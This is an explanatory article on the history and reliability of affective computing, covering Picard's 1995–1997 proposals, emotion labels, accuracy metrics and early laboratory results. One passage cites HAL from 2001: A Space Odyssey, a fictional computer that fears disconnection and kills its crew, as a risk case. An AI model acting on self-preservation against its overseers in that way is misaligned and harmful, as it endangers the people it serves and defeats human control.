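# Affective computing since 1997: what emotion-aware machines promised and how their reliability has been tested

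## What a machine measures when it is said to recognise emotion

Rosalind Picard defined affective computing in a 1995 MIT Media Laboratory technical report, *Affective Computing*, as computing that "relates to, arises from, or influences emotions". The 1997 book of the same name added the word "deliberately" before "influences". The definition covers machines that show emotion as well as machines that detect it. Detection has grown into several research fields, which *Modelling Emotions is an Elusive Pursuit in Affective Computing* (2026) divides mainly by whether they study faces, speech, or combinations of the two with text. A typical system takes in a video clip or a stretch of speech and outputs a word such as "angry", or a number for how pleasant the person's mood seems. What that output means depends on which part of an emotion the sensors could pick up and on who decided what the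 right answer was.

### State, experience and expression

In the 1995 report, Picard distinguished three things that people conflate in everyday speech. A person's emotional state is their condition while having an emotion. Their emotional experience is what they consciously perceive of that state. Their emotional expression is what they reveal to others, on purpose or not. A nervous person may keep their voice steady and still have clammy hands.

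Sensors measure only outward expressions and bodily changes too slight for another person to notice. A camera records moving skin, a microphone records sound pressure, and an electrode on the finger records how well the skin conducts electricity, which changes with sweat. The emotional state has to be guessed from these signals. Picard acknowledged this in the book, asking readers to take "recognizing emotions" as shorthand for inferring a state from expressions, behaviour and the situation. She thought a fair target was to do this as well as another person, which is better than chance but well short of perfect.

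A machine's guess about a feeling can be wrong because feelings, bodies and behaviour do not always move together. A raised heart rate, for example, may come from exercise. Cuve, Harper and colleagues (2023), in *Coherence and divergence in autonomic‐subjective affective space*, report that earlier experiments found little evidence that what people say they feel matches involuntary responses such as heart rate and sweating. Constructionist theories, which *Emotional Coherence Under Hypoxia and Aging* summarised in July 2026, predict a modest link that varies with context, because they hold that the brain builds a conscious feeling out of bodily signals, the situation and the person's own concepts. Psychologists also dispute how much a face reveals about emotion, as Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) explain in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*. One instrument cannot simply replace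 another, so researchers choose the one that suits the component of emotion they want to measure. *Measuring dynamic emotional experiences in response to media stimuli* describes using self-report for experience, physiological sensors for basic dimensions such as arousal, and analysis of facial movement for expression.

### Categories and dimensions

Before a machine can name an emotion, someone has to define the possible answers. Two schemes for doing this still dominate, according to *Affective Computing in Serious Games for Physical Rehabilitation*, a review from July 2026.

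One scheme uses a short list of basic emotion categories. Picard's book found that theorists had proposed between two and twenty. Fear, anger, sadness and joy appeared most often, followed by disgust and surprise, but the lists diverged after those six. The psychologist Paul Ekman reached the same six using criteria that included a distinctive facial expression shared by people everywhere. Many of the best-known datasets, including FER2013 for faces and EmoDB for speech, take their labels from a list of this kind. *Modelling Emotions is an Elusive Pursuit in Affective Computing* accepts that such labels are convenient for computation but argues that they hide ambiguous and mixed cases.

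The other scheme places an emotion on continuous scales. Valence runs from unpleasant to pleasant, and arousal, which speech researchers often call activation, runs from calm to excited. The two scales form a plane, and *An Overview of Stress Analysis Based on Physiological Signals* gives an example for each quarter: excitement (pleasant, high arousal), relaxation (pleasant, low arousal), anger (unpleasant, high arousal) and sadness (unpleasant, low arousal). The plane loses some important distinctions. Intense fear and intense anger fall in the same region, although a frightened person and an angry one may be about to do very different things. Some researchers add a third scale, dominance, for how much someone feels in control.

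Picard treated the choice as a practical one, like choosing whether to describe light as particles or waves. A program's ability to sort clips into six categories does not show that people have six emotions.

### Action units, and the example of a smile

The Facial Action Coding System (FACS), which Ekman and Wallace Friesen published in 1978, also describes faces, but without emotion words. It breaks every visible facial movement into numbered action units. *Assessing Automated Facial Action Unit Detection Systems* (Namba, Sato and colleagues, 2021) gives the two units that matter most for a smile. In action unit 12, the zygomatic major muscle pulls the corners of the lips. In action unit 6, the outer part of the muscle around the eye contracts and raises the cheeks.

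A smile can have unit 12 without unit 6. Psychologists call a smile with both a Duchenne smile, after the nineteenth-century French physician who studied it, and Ekman hypothesised that it marks real enjoyment. In the experiment reported in *The Duchenne smile* (1990), people watched pleasant and unpleasant films alone while researchers recorded their faces, their brain activity and their own reports of what they felt. Unlike other smiles, Duchenne smiles were more common during the pleasant films and went with reports of positive emotion.

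The code "6+12" describes only muscle movements. Their link to enjoyment is a separate hypothesis that needed its own experiment. Software often separates description from interpretation too. *Dynamics of facial actions for assessing smile genuineness* describes a two-stage approach in which a program first detects the action units and then interprets them. A program can therefore misinterpret action units that it has detected correctly.

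### From sensor to label

The steps inside a recognition system are easiest to follow in a particular case. Schuller, Steidl and Batliner (2009), in *The INTERSPEECH 2009 Emotion Challenge*, set up a public contest on recordings of 51 German-speaking children, aged 10 to 13, who were giving orders to Sony's robot dog Aibo. One of the systems that the organisers supplied for comparison worked like this:

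1. A wireless headset microphone picked up the child's voice. The researchers cut the recordings into short chunks, 18,216 in all.
2. Software measured 16 properties of the sound from moment to moment, such as pitch, energy and the shape of the spectrum, and also how fast each was changing. It then boiled each of these 32 tracks down to 12 statistics for the whole chunk, such as the mean, the range and the slope. The result was a list of 384 numbers, the features.
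3. A classifier, here a support vector machine, received the features of the training chunks along with the label that people had given each chunk. Training consisted of finding the boundaries that best separated chunks with different labels.
4. For a new chunk, the classifier worked out on which side of the boundaries the 384 numbers fell, and put out one of five labels: anger, emphatic, neutral, positive or rest.

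Newer systems use a neural network for much of the second step, and the network learns its own features from raw sound or pixels. *What You Feel Is Not What They See* (El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost, 2026), for instance, started from WavLM, a network that had already learned general patterns of speech, and retrained its last three layers to predict valence and arousal. Training adjusts both old and new systems to reproduce the labels in their training data, so a well-trained program will also reproduce any errors those labels contain about the speakers.

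### Where the right answers come from

These reference labels come from three kinds of source, and a "correct" output means something different with each.

A director may, for example, have asked an actor to say a sentence angrily. The program is then correct if it identifies the emotion the director asked for, whether or not the actor felt it.

The labels may come from observers who watched or listened and judged the emotion. For the Aibo recordings, five advanced students of linguistics labelled every word, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it. No three agreed on 4,707 of the 48,401 words. An output is correct here if it matches the answer most listeners would have given. *The Emotion-Memory Link* (2025) describes observer labels as more common than self-reports in affective computing, largely because outside annotators are easier to organise and several of them can label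 the same moment to even out individual judgments.

The third source is the person in the recording, who reports their own feelings. Agreement with this self-report is as close as a test can come to the person's experience. The report is still indirect evidence of the emotional state because, as Picard noted, most people have trouble recognising their own feelings and putting them into words.

Observers often disagree with the people they observe about what those people feel. *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025) compared the emotions that participants in customer-service conversations reported for their own messages with the labels that outside annotators gave those messages. Agreement averaged about 0.21 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. A program that copied those annotators perfectly would still have often disagreed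 with the participants' own reports.

### Kinds of recording and kinds of test

Researchers distinguish between posed expressions, made on request; induced expressions, provoked in the laboratory by a film or task; and spontaneous expressions, which occur unprompted in ordinary life. Researchers do not use the terms consistently. *Human and machine validation of 14 databases of dynamic facial expressions* drew on nine databases of posed faces and five of "spontaneous" ones, but the makers of those five had elicited the expressions with videos or tasks, so "induced" is the better word. The Aibo recordings are also induced, because a hidden operator controlled the dog and sometimes made it disobey to provoke the children. Data "in the wild" come from outside the laboratory, often from YouTube, with whatever light, noise and behaviour the original video had.

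The evidence is mixed on whether posed expressions are easier for machines to read, as many researchers have expected. Picard expected the same of deliberate expression. Namba and colleagues ran three programs that detect action units on posed faces, YouTube clips and conversations among strangers. They scored each program by the chance that it would rate a frame containing a given action unit above a frame without it, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. OpenFace, a free program, averaged 0.81 on the posed faces and 0.72 on each of the other sets, but the difference was not statistically significant. FaceReader, a commercial program, did worse on posed faces (0.55) than on YouTube clips (0.67). The comparison is rough because the three databases did not cover the same action units, but it suggests that a program's score on one kind of recording is a poor guide to its score on another.

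The choice of people in a test matters as much as the choice of recordings. In a person-dependent test, the program has already trained on other recordings of the same people. A person-independent test uses only people who were not in the training data, which is much harder because voices and faces vary a great deal between individuals. Schuller and colleagues complained that most speech studies before 2009 either tested on speakers from the training data or divided their recordings at random, which could put the same speaker in both the training and test sets. Their own contest used recordings of 26 children from one school for training and 25 from another for testing. An even stricter test uses a different database altogether.

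A person-dependent score can be useful for a personal computer. Picard argued in 1995 that such a computer needs to understand only its owner. But the score does not show how well a system would recognise emotion in strangers, such as job applicants or airport passengers.

### Scores

The simplest score is accuracy, the share of answers that are correct. It is misleading when one category is much more common than the others, as "neutral" usually is in recordings of ordinary life. Suppose a test has 90 neutral clips and 10 angry ones. A program that always answers "neutral" would be 90% accurate but would miss every angry clip.

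Unweighted average recall corrects for this. Recall is the share of a category's clips that the program finds, and the unweighted average gives every category the same weight, however rare it is. In the example, recall is 100% for neutral and 0% for angry, so the average is 50%, the same as coin-flipping would give. The Aibo contest had the same problem. With the labels reduced to negative and non-negative, a program that always chose the larger class would have had 70.1% accuracy but 50% unweighted average recall, so the organisers made unweighted average recall their main measure. Speech researchers often call it unweighted accuracy, and *Speech Emotion Recognition with ASR Integration* (2026) calls it the most common measure in the field.

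Cohen's kappa compares two sets of category labels, either a program's against a person's or two people's against each other, and takes out the agreement that chance alone would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of agreement and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance, given how often each side uses each label. The program that labels every clip "neutral" agrees with the reference on 90% of clips, but chance agreement is also 90%, so its kappa is 0. *Toward Affective XAI* (2021) gives the usual interpretation, in which values from 0.41 to 0.60 indicate moderate agreement and values from 0.61 to 0.80 indicate substantial agreement.

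Ratings of valence and arousal need a different measure, because an answer can be nearly right. The standard one is the concordance correlation coefficient, or CCC:

$$\mathrm{CCC} = \frac{2\rho\,s_a s_b}{(m_a - m_b)^2 + s_a^2 + s_b^2}$$

In the formula, $a$ stands for the reference ratings, $b$ for the predictions, $m$ for a mean, $s$ for a standard deviation and $\rho$ for the ordinary (Pearson) correlation. The CCC runs from −1 to 1. Unlike the ordinary correlation, it penalises predictions that rise and fall with the reference ratings but are consistently too high or too low, as *Emotion Recognition from the perspective of Activity Recognition* (2024) points out. If the reference ratings have a standard deviation of 1 and every prediction is exactly 2 points too high, the ordinary correlation is 1 and the CCC is 2/(4 + 1 + 1), or about 0.33.

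El-Tawil and colleagues used the CCC to measure how closely observers' ratings of emotion matched speakers' own. In MuSE, a collection of unscripted monologues of about two minutes, speakers rated their feelings directly after talking. The observers' ratings, averaged over each monologue, had a CCC with the speakers' of 0.35 for valence and −0.18 for arousal, so the observers' arousal ratings were no guide to the speakers' own. In IEMOCAP, a set of acted conversations, the figures were 0.78 and 0.56. The performers there rated themselves only after watching the recordings, which put them in much the same position as an observer, and the researchers think this probably explains the closer match.

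The programs were no more accurate than the labels they had learned from. WavLM, trained on observers' ratings of podcast speech, reached a CCC of 0.48 for arousal on MuSE when compared with observers' ratings, but 0.03 when compared with the speakers' own. For valence, the same change lowered the scores of two models that read transcripts from above 0.6 to about 0.3. Agreement with the speakers was much higher when they talked about something personally important. The language model gpt-oss-20B reached 0.8 for valence on the MuSE monologues with the highest importance score, while agreement was close to zero on those with low scores. However, gpt-oss-20B had also assigned the importance scores, and the researchers checked only a tenth of them by hand, for obvious errors.

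## Picard's proposal, 1995 to 1997

When Rosalind Picard wrote the 1995 report, colleagues knew her for software that searched image collections by content. In a 2010 memoir, *Affective Computing: From Laughter to IEEE*, Picard recalled that her group could build filters that detected edges and movement in roughly the way the visual cortex does, but no filter could identify which part of a scene a person would care about. That problem led her to read about how the brain handles attention and memory, and she found that the regions responsible for both also had a role in emotion.

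Picard made two arguments in the report and the 1997 book. The first was that emotion is part of intelligent thought, so an intelligent machine may need something like it. The second was that people show emotion to whatever they interact with, including computers, so a computer that recognizes it will serve them better. The second argument is enough to justify emotion recognition, although Picard gave the first more space in the book's introduction.

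### Emotion in decisions and perception

The evidence on decisions came from the neurologist Antonio Damasio, whose book *Descartes' Error* had appeared in 1994. Damasio described patients with damage to the frontal lobes, the part of the cortex behind the forehead, who did well on intelligence tests and showed little emotion. They kept putting money into failing investments, and they lost jobs, friends and families. Picard wrote that one might have expected such people to be unusually rational, like Mr Spock in *Star Trek*. A patient known as Elliot, whose damage came from a brain tumour, could not settle on a time for an appointment and would weigh one slot against another indefinitely.

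Damasio proposed that Elliot lacked "somatic markers", the good or bad feelings that experience attaches to particular choices. In a healthy person, bad feelings rule out some options before any deliberate comparison, leaving only a few to think through. Picard connected this with a point made by the reasoning researchers Johnson-Laird and Shafir, that infinitely many conclusions follow from any set of premises and logic does not show which are worth drawing. She compared Elliot to the artificial intelligence programs of the time, which stored expert knowledge as long lists of rules but could not judge what mattered. She concluded that to be good at decisions, computers "will have to have emotions or emotion-like mechanisms" working alongside their rules.

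For perception, Picard relied on the neurologist Richard Cytowic's studies of synaesthesia, in which one sense sets off another, so that a person may feel shapes while tasting food. Cytowic expected more activity in the cortex during these episodes, but his scans of blood flow pointed to a collapse there and a rise in the limbic system, a group of structures below the cortex that Picard called the seat of emotion, memory and attention. This is weak evidence about emotion, since the same structures serve memory and attention too. Joseph LeDoux's experiments on rats were more direct. He and his colleagues removed the part of the cortex that handles sound, and the rats could still learn to fear a tone that came before an electric shock. A faster route through the amygdala, a limbic structure, was enough for this learning, but only with simple sounds.

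The philosopher and AI researcher Aaron Sloman thought the argument from Damasio's patients was plainly invalid. Sloman (2009), in *Damasio's Error*, reduced it to three lines: frontal damage impairs emotion; frontal damage impairs intelligence; therefore intelligence requires emotion. He compared this to arguing that a car needs a working horn to start because damage to the battery both silences the horn and stops the car from starting. The brain injury may likewise have destroyed something that emotion and good judgment both depend on. Sloman says he first published the objection in 1998 and 1999, and he names Picard's book among those that had quoted Damasio with approval.

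He accepted that the conclusion might still be true for other reasons, but he doubted it. He argued that people can learn to choose between conflicting motives coldly, by following preferences or principles, and that calling every preference an emotion would make the claim trivial. This is a problem for Picard's phrase "emotion-like mechanisms". A chess program that scores positions and drops the bad ones already narrows its search, which is what Damasio said somatic markers do. If such scoring counts as emotion-like, computers had emotion-like mechanisms long before 1995. Otherwise, Elliot's troubles give no clear reason to think that a machine needs anything more than scoring.

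### Emotion in communication

The other argument drew on experiments by Clifford Nass, Byron Reeves and colleagues at Stanford University. They repeated classic studies of how people treat one another, but replaced one of the people with a computer. In one experiment, participants took a short lesson from a computer and then evaluated its performance, either on the same computer or on a different one. People tend to be kinder about someone's work when talking to that person than to a third party. Participants were likewise kinder when they gave their evaluation on the computer that had taught them. The general pattern held even for computer science students, who knew that the machines had no feelings.

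Picard inferred that people express emotion to computers as naturally as they do to each other, and that the computers of the day detected none of it. A frustrated user, for example, might click repeatedly on something that did not work. The Stanford experiments support her inference only in part, because being polite to a computer is not the same as showing it one's feelings. Sloman's objection does not affect her argument, which does not require the computer to feel anything.

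### Four cases, and machines that "have" emotions

In the 1995 report, Picard sorted computers by whether they can perceive affect (emotions and moods) and whether they can express it.

| | Cannot express affect | Can express affect |
|---|---|---|
| Cannot perceive affect | I. Most computers in 1995 | II. Computers with natural-sounding voices or expressive faces |
| Can perceive affect | III. Computers that adjust to the user's state, such as a tutor | IV. Computers that do both |

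Case II was the most advanced of the three affective kinds in 1995, though it was still in its infancy. Picard's simplest example of it was the smiling disk icon on the Macintosh. She thought case III would reassure people who disliked the idea of an emotional computer, because such a machine detects feelings without displaying any. A case IV machine would also display feelings, but she stressed that emotion need not drive its behaviour.

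Picard left the ability of computers to induce emotions in people out of the table because, she wrote, all media already do this. She also left out computers that act on emotions of their own, because the ethical questions were too large for the report. When she wrote of a computer "having" emotions, she was only describing its state. For example, "frustration" could be the name for the state of a machine that has received too much conflicting information. She doubted that electronic computers would ever have feelings, but she ended the report by suggesting that they might need to "have emotions" to make intelligent decisions.

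The book goes further. MIT Technology Review's *Thinking About Emotional Machines* (1998), a review of it, quotes the preface, where Picard lists having emotions among the abilities that computers will need if they are to be genuinely intelligent. The table of contents, which the bookseller TextbookRush reproduces, divides the subject of computers that "have" emotions into five parts:

1. emergent emotions and emotional behaviour;
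2. fast primary emotions, a term Picard took from Damasio for immediate reactions to certain features of the world;
3. cognitively generated emotions, which come from reasoning about a situation;
4. emotional experience;
5. interactions between body and mind.

An engineer could imitate most of this list in software without settling whether the machine feels anything. The exception is the fourth part, emotional experience, which Picard had defined as what a person consciously perceives. Picard (2003) pointed out that in the book she had expressed "serious doubt" about machines that might actually have feelings.

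### What "recognising emotions" meant

In the report, Picard limited the phrase to measuring behaviour that corresponds "with high probability" to an emotion or a mixture of emotions. The book's definition also included reasoning about the situation. For example, a computer with data showing that its owner's lottery number has come up can predict elation, but must revise that prediction if the owner walks in looking distraught because the ticket is missing.

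People can have different bodily responses to the same emotion, a well-known difficulty for emotion recognition. Picard answered that a machine did not have to work for everybody. Nicholas Negroponte, the director of the Media Laboratory, had argued years earlier that a speech recognition program that understood only its owner would still be useful, because it could pass on what the owner said to the rest of the world. Similarly, an emotion recogniser needed only to find a consistent pattern for one person in one kind of situation. The computer would also need information about that situation, such as whether its owner was climbing stairs or had a lot of money in a falling stock market.

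Picard could therefore set aside the question of whether any expressions are universal. In the book, she left it for later, after researchers had measured many individuals separately and could look for patterns they had in common.

The comparison with speech is weak in one respect, however, because people who train a dictation program know which words they have just said, whereas people who train an emotion recogniser have to tell it what they were feeling. Picard herself observed that most people find this hard. A personal model avoids the differences between people, but it still needs reliable reference labels.

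### The hidden Markov model

Picard's main technical suggestion was the hidden Markov model, already familiar from speech recognition. The model treats a person as being in exactly one of a few states at any moment, which in her example were interest, distress and joy. The states are "hidden" because a machine can observe only things that depend on them, such as changes in the voice. One set of probabilities gives the chance of moving from each state to each other state. She expected a pupil, for instance, to pass from interest to joy more often than from distress to joy. A second set gives the chance of each observation in each state.

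Her diagram has no numbers, but a simplified version with two states and invented figures shows how the model works. Suppose a computer tutor estimates a 0.7 probability that a pupil is interested and a 0.3 probability that the pupil is distressed. From one moment to the next, the pupil stays in the same state with probability 0.8 and switches with probability 0.2. The pupil speaks in a raised voice 20% of the time when interested and 60% when distressed. The tutor now detects a raised voice.

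It first allows for the chance that the pupil's state has changed since the last estimate:

$$P(\text{distress}) = 0.3 \times 0.8 + 0.7 \times 0.2 = 0.38$$

The chance of interest is therefore 0.62. The tutor then takes account of the voice, using Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{distress} \mid \text{raised voice}) = \frac{0.38 \times 0.6}{0.38 \times 0.6 + 0.62 \times 0.2} = \frac{0.228}{0.352} \approx 0.65$$

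One raised voice has moved the estimate of distress from 0.3 to about 0.65. A second would increase it to about 0.81, while a normal voice at the next moment would lower it to about 0.42.

The result depends on how much more often this pupil raises their voice in distress than in interest. If the pupil did so equally often in both states, a raised voice would carry no information, and the estimate would stay at 0.38. This is a good reason to fit the model to one person and one context. Picard suggested separate models for home and work, or for time spent with one's children and with one's boss. To interpret a whole lesson, she proposed the Viterbi algorithm, which finds the sequence of states that best explains all the observations.

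The model can identify only the states its designer gave it. It would classify a bored pupil as some mixture of interested and distressed. Picard noted that a designer could add more states, including one for no emotion, or let the computer find its own by looking for clusters in the measurements. These clusters would have no names, so someone would still have to work out which emotion, if any, each one represented.

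### Borrowings from Clynes and Ekman, and the programs of 1997

The idea that emotion shapes whatever movement a person is making came from Manfred Clynes, a concert-level pianist and inventor whom Picard thanked first in the report's acknowledgements. Clynes built the sentograph, a device that recorded how people pressed a finger against a button that did not move. He measured thousands of people and reported a distinct pressure curve for each of several states, including anger, hate, grief, love, joy, sex and reverence. Foot pressure gave similar curves, as did chin pressure in a patient paralysed from the neck down. Picard adopted Clynes's term "sentic modulation" for the way emotion alters movement, voice and the rest of the body.

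Picard took the Facial Action Coding System from Paul Ekman, along with his theory that certain facial movements accompany certain basic emotions. Reverence and love are not among Ekman's six emotions, so the two men's lists do not match. She could borrow from both because her plan did not require either list to be complete.

By 1997, several programs used Ekman's categories. Irfan Essa and Alex Pentland's program classified facial expressions on video with 98% accuracy, but the test involved only eight people, all making the expressions deliberately, and one of the six categories was a raised eyebrow. The program typically took five minutes for each expression. Yaser Yacoob and Larry Davis's program was right on about 80% of 116 expressions by 32 people.

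Emotion was harder to recognise in voices. Deb Roy and Pentland trained and tested a separate model for each speaker to tell approving sentences from disapproving ones. The models were right between 65% and 88% of the time, depending on the speaker, about as often as human listeners. Janet Cahn made a speech synthesiser sound emotional by adjusting 17 settings, such as pitch and timing. Listeners choosing among six emotions identified sadness 91% of the time and the others about half the time, compared with 17% expected from guessing.

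Picard called all these results preliminary and said other researchers needed to confirm them. She wrote that none of the face programs could recognise the emotion behind an expression. They would classify a forced smile as happiness and miss the joy of someone who kept a straight face. Her own group had just begun to look for emotions in bodily signals, using recordings of a single actress.

### The promised applications

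The report's leading example was a computer piano teacher that would watch its pupil as well as listen. It would give harder exercises to a pupil who was playing well and enjoying it, and would slow down and encourage one who was frustrated and making mistakes. If the pupil seemed distressed but was playing correctly, the computer would have to consider other explanations, such as a sad piece of music or a sticking key. In the book, Picard added that the computer should not always try to cheer the pupil up or make the lesson easier.

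She described many other uses, assuming "modest success" in matching one person's signals to a few emotional states. The table lists the main ones from the 1995 report.

| Promised use | What the computer would pick up | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching | Interest, pleasure and distress | Change the pace, offer hints or encouragement |
| Personal software assistants | Annoyance at too much information | Send fewer news stories, or different ones |
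| Searching film and video | Which scenes make people gasp or grin | Index scenes by emotion and skip to the exciting parts |
| Email | Face, voice, typing rhythm, skin conductivity | Send the writer's tone along with the words |
| Feedback on one's own expression | How one's face and voice come across | Help people whom others often misunderstand |
| Wearable health monitors | Pulse, breathing, skin conductivity, posture | Find causes of stress, warn the wearer or alert a medical service |
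| Rooms and cars | The occupant's mood | Adjust lighting, temperature and music |
| Entertainment | The reactions of an audience or player | Change the performance, award points for courage |
| Design and shopping | Signs of liking and disliking | Learn a person's taste and suggest things to buy |
| Research on emotion | Signals from daily life | Supply data that laboratories cannot |

The book's chapter on applications has a section on helping autistic people. Elsewhere in the book, Picard proposed that a speech synthesiser might set its tone automatically from the feelings of the person speaking through it. Researchers later tested the proposed uses in teaching, autism and health.

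The uses need very different levels of accuracy. A music player that misjudges its owner's mood plays the wrong song, but a medical alert that makes the same mistake may send for unnecessary help or fail to send for help when it is needed. Picard did not say how accurate a system would have to be for each use. She imagined two people who wore computers and had both agreed to be read by them, with one computer whispering that the other person was "not entirely truthful". She remarked that such a device would soon show how reliable lie detectors are.

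### Risks, and the demand that machines show what they infer

A student asked Picard whether the subject was better left unexplored. Picard, who was then considering only computers that recognise and induce emotion, answered that the worst outcome might be "emotion manipulation for malicious purposes". Films, music, advertising and politics already manipulated people's emotions, so she saw no reason not to use computers to understand the process better. Her answer left out an important difference between a film, which cannot detect how its viewers feel, and the "computer director" proposed in her report, which would keep adjusting the characters in a story until the viewer felt for them.

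Picard considered it far more sinister for a computer to act on emotions of its own. Her example was HAL, the spaceship computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which becomes afraid of being disconnected and kills most of the crew. She believed that computers were unlikely to become creative and intelligent without emotion, but that emotion would also make them unpredictable. She suggested that computers with the power to kill should either have no emotions or pass the kind of psychological tests that pilots take.

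Her main safeguard, which she called affective symmetry, was that a computer reading people's emotions should show them what it has read. The idea came from videophone experiments at Bell Labs, where she and her colleagues found that they liked to see the picture of themselves that the other person was seeing. This display would help engineers find errors, and would also give users more precise feedback on their expressions than other people usually offer. If computers ever had emotional states, those should be visible too, which would have let HAL's crew notice its fear in time.

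Symmetry works best when the computer belongs to the person whose emotions it reads. Wearers could see the computer's guess, correct it and choose whether to share it. Picard suggested that office workers might reveal only a few states, such as interest and pleasure. But she also proposed that a bank could record how newcomers felt on walking in, compared with how they felt at a competitor's. Showing those customers the result would give them no control over what the bank did with it. The book has a chapter on potential concerns, with sections on privacy, lie detection and centralised control, but MIT Technology Review judged that it did not treat the ethical questions in depth.

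### Early reception

The fullest account of how other researchers reacted is Picard's memoir in the first issue of *IEEE Transactions on Affective Computing*. Picard warned readers that she was not a historian, and disclosed that she was co-founder, chief scientist and chairman of Affectiva, a company that made sensors she and her students had developed.

Picard had not wanted to work on emotion. As a woman in engineering who would soon be considered for tenure, she feared that the subject would ruin her reputation, and she first looked for someone else to take it up, "ideally male and established". Clynes had told her that an audience of scientists once laughed him off the stage. A journal known for printing bold ideas rejected a revised version of her report, and one reviewer thought it better suited to an in-flight magazine. She never resubmitted it. Larry Rabiner, whose introduction to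 hidden Markov models she had cited in the report, asked her after one of her talks why she was wasting time on a problem that was very hard and did not matter.

Conferences turned down Picard's first research papers too. Reviewers for a computer vision conference objected that her paper on emotion recognition had no computer vision in it. The objection was fair, since she described the paper as being about physiological signals. The Association for Computing Machinery found that another paper matched none of its topics in human-computer interaction, which is harder to understand. She began putting phrases such as "Signal processing for" in her titles, and a signal-processing conference accepted the papers.

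Most of Picard's support came from outside peer review. Negroponte invited her to write about the idea with him in his *Wired* column, and the Media Laboratory's corporate sponsors gave money without conditions. Peter Hart, a respected researcher in pattern recognition, urged her to drop image retrieval, and in July 1995 he hosted her first talk on affective computing outside MIT. She renamed her research group "Affective Computing" the following month. When MIT considered her for tenure, she had the new book and some conference papers but no peer-reviewed journal article on affective computing. The laboratory's director told her the case had gone through easily.

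*MIT Technology Review*, the university's magazine, reviewed the book in January 1998. The reviewer welcomed it as a groundbreaking proposal but placed it "somewhere between science and science fiction". To the reviewer, the technical chapters made substantial results seem many years off.

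## First laboratory results, 1998 to 2008

Picard had planned for a computer that would learn one person's emotional patterns. The first thorough test of this plan had one participant, Jennifer Healey, a doctoral student in Picard's group. Picard, Vyzas and Healey (2001) reported in *Toward Machine Emotional Intelligence* that their program, using her bodily signals, was 81% accurate at identifying which of eight emotions she intended to feel, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

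### One person, eight emotions

In her doctoral thesis, *Wearable and Automotive Systems for Affect Recognition from Physiology*, Healey (2000) describes the procedure, which she took from Manfred Clynes along with his list of emotions. In each session she sat still while a computer voice named the emotions one at a time, always in the same order. She tried to feel each one for three to five minutes, using mental images and pressing Clynes's sentograph at each click of a metronome. Sensors sometimes fell off and software sometimes lost files, so 32 days of work produced 20 complete sessions, or 160 episodes.

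| Intended emotion | Healey's image for it | Her rating (arousal, valence) | Episodes recognised, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No emotion | Blank paper in a typewriter | Low, neutral | 17 |
| Anger | A person who made her angry | Very high, very negative | 17 |
| Hate | Injustice and cruelty | Low, negative | 14 |
| Grief | Losing her mother, or a mother with a deformed child | High, negative | 15 |
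| Platonic love | A childhood summer with her family | Low, positive | 17 |
| Romantic love | Romantic encounters | Very high, positive | 14 |
| Joy | Beethoven's "Ode to Joy" | Medium to high, positive | 17 |
| Reverence | Church and prayer | Very low, neutral | 19 |

Four sensors recorded tension in a jaw muscle, skin conductance, breathing and the pulse in one hand. Software calculated heart rate from the pulse. Healey reduced each episode to 11 features. One was average jaw tension. Four were average heart rate, average skin conductance, and how steeply each rose or fell. The other six described breathing, including how much of it was fast or slow. Elias Vyzas, another member of the group, added more statistics, for a total of 40 features.

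Forty features are a lot for 20 examples of each emotion, because a classifier can easily find patterns that are there by accident. The researchers therefore combined two ways of cutting them down. Sequential floating forward search builds up a set of features one at a time, adding whichever helps classification most and dropping earlier choices that have stopped helping. Fisher projection then looks for weighted sums of the features that keep episodes of the same emotion close together and different emotions far apart. For a set of weights $w$, it maximises

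$$J(w) = \frac{w^{\top} S_B\, w}{w^{\top} S_W\, w}$$

where $S_B$ measures how far apart the averages for the emotions lie and $S_W$ measures how widely episodes of the same emotion scatter. The program classified each episode after training on the other 159. The search alone gave 65% accuracy, the projection alone 77.5%, and the two together 81.25%.

The scatter within each emotion was large because Healey's signals changed so much from day to day. According to *Toward Machine Emotional Intelligence*, different emotions on one day tended to resemble each other more than the same emotion did on different days. A program that learned her typical reading for joy on one day and applied it on another would often have been wrong. Healey dealt with part of the problem by expressing skin conductance as a fraction of that day's range, but she could only do this after the session was over.

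Many psychologists, following work by Stanley Schachter and Jerome Singer in the 1960s, believed that bodily signals could show only how aroused a person was. Picard pointed out in 2003 that the program with 81% accuracy had also separated emotions with similar arousal but different valence. Healey's 11 features on their own were much better at distinguishing arousal than valence. One version of her classifier correctly identified 80% of high-arousal episodes and 88% of low-arousal ones, but when it had to separate negative episodes from positive ones, it correctly identified only half of the negative ones.

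It is hard to know what the full set of 40 features detected. Average jaw tension was about three times as high in anger as in the episodes with no emotion, but anyone can clench their jaw on purpose. The fixed order of the emotions is a more serious weakness, because a signal that drifted steadily through each half-hour session would have separated early emotions from late ones whatever Healey felt. She was unsure how closely her acted episodes matched emotions outside the laboratory. Picard compared the task to early speech recognition, in which a program only had to decide which of eight digits someone had spoken, and warned against concluding that computers could recognise people's emotions with 80% accuracy.

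For *Emotion Recognition Based on Physiological Changes in Music Listening* (2008), Kim and André recorded several people over many weeks, using music to induce emotions. Their program distinguished four combinations of valence and arousal with 95% accuracy when it had trained on data from the person being tested, and 70% when it had not.

### Stress behind the wheel

Healey next tried to record emotion in daily life with a computer carried in a satchel, but movement swamped the signals. In a separate test of five people, standing up raised the heart rate by 15 to 22 beats a minute, while the largest change in the emotion experiments she cited was 8 beats. Her own record for one day has a jump in skin conductance labelled "coffee". She could not tell whether it came from an emotion, the caffeine or the pressure of her fingers on the cup.

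Drivers stay in their seats, which removes much of this problem. Healey and Picard (2005), in *Detecting Stress During Real-World Driving Tasks Using Physiological Sensors*, sent volunteers along a fixed route of more than 20 miles around Boston. Each drive began and ended with 15 minutes of rest in a garage and included a busy city street and a stretch of motorway. Three people drove the route seven times each and six drove it once. The researchers had complete recordings from 24 of the 27 drives.

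The researchers took 112 five-minute segments from the drivers' recordings and labelled them by situation, with rest as low stress, motorway driving as medium and city driving as high. For each segment they calculated 22 features from heart rate, breathing, shoulder tension, and skin conductance on the hand and foot. A simple classifier used with a Fisher projection made three mistakes, all between motorway and city driving, for a reported accuracy of 97.4%.

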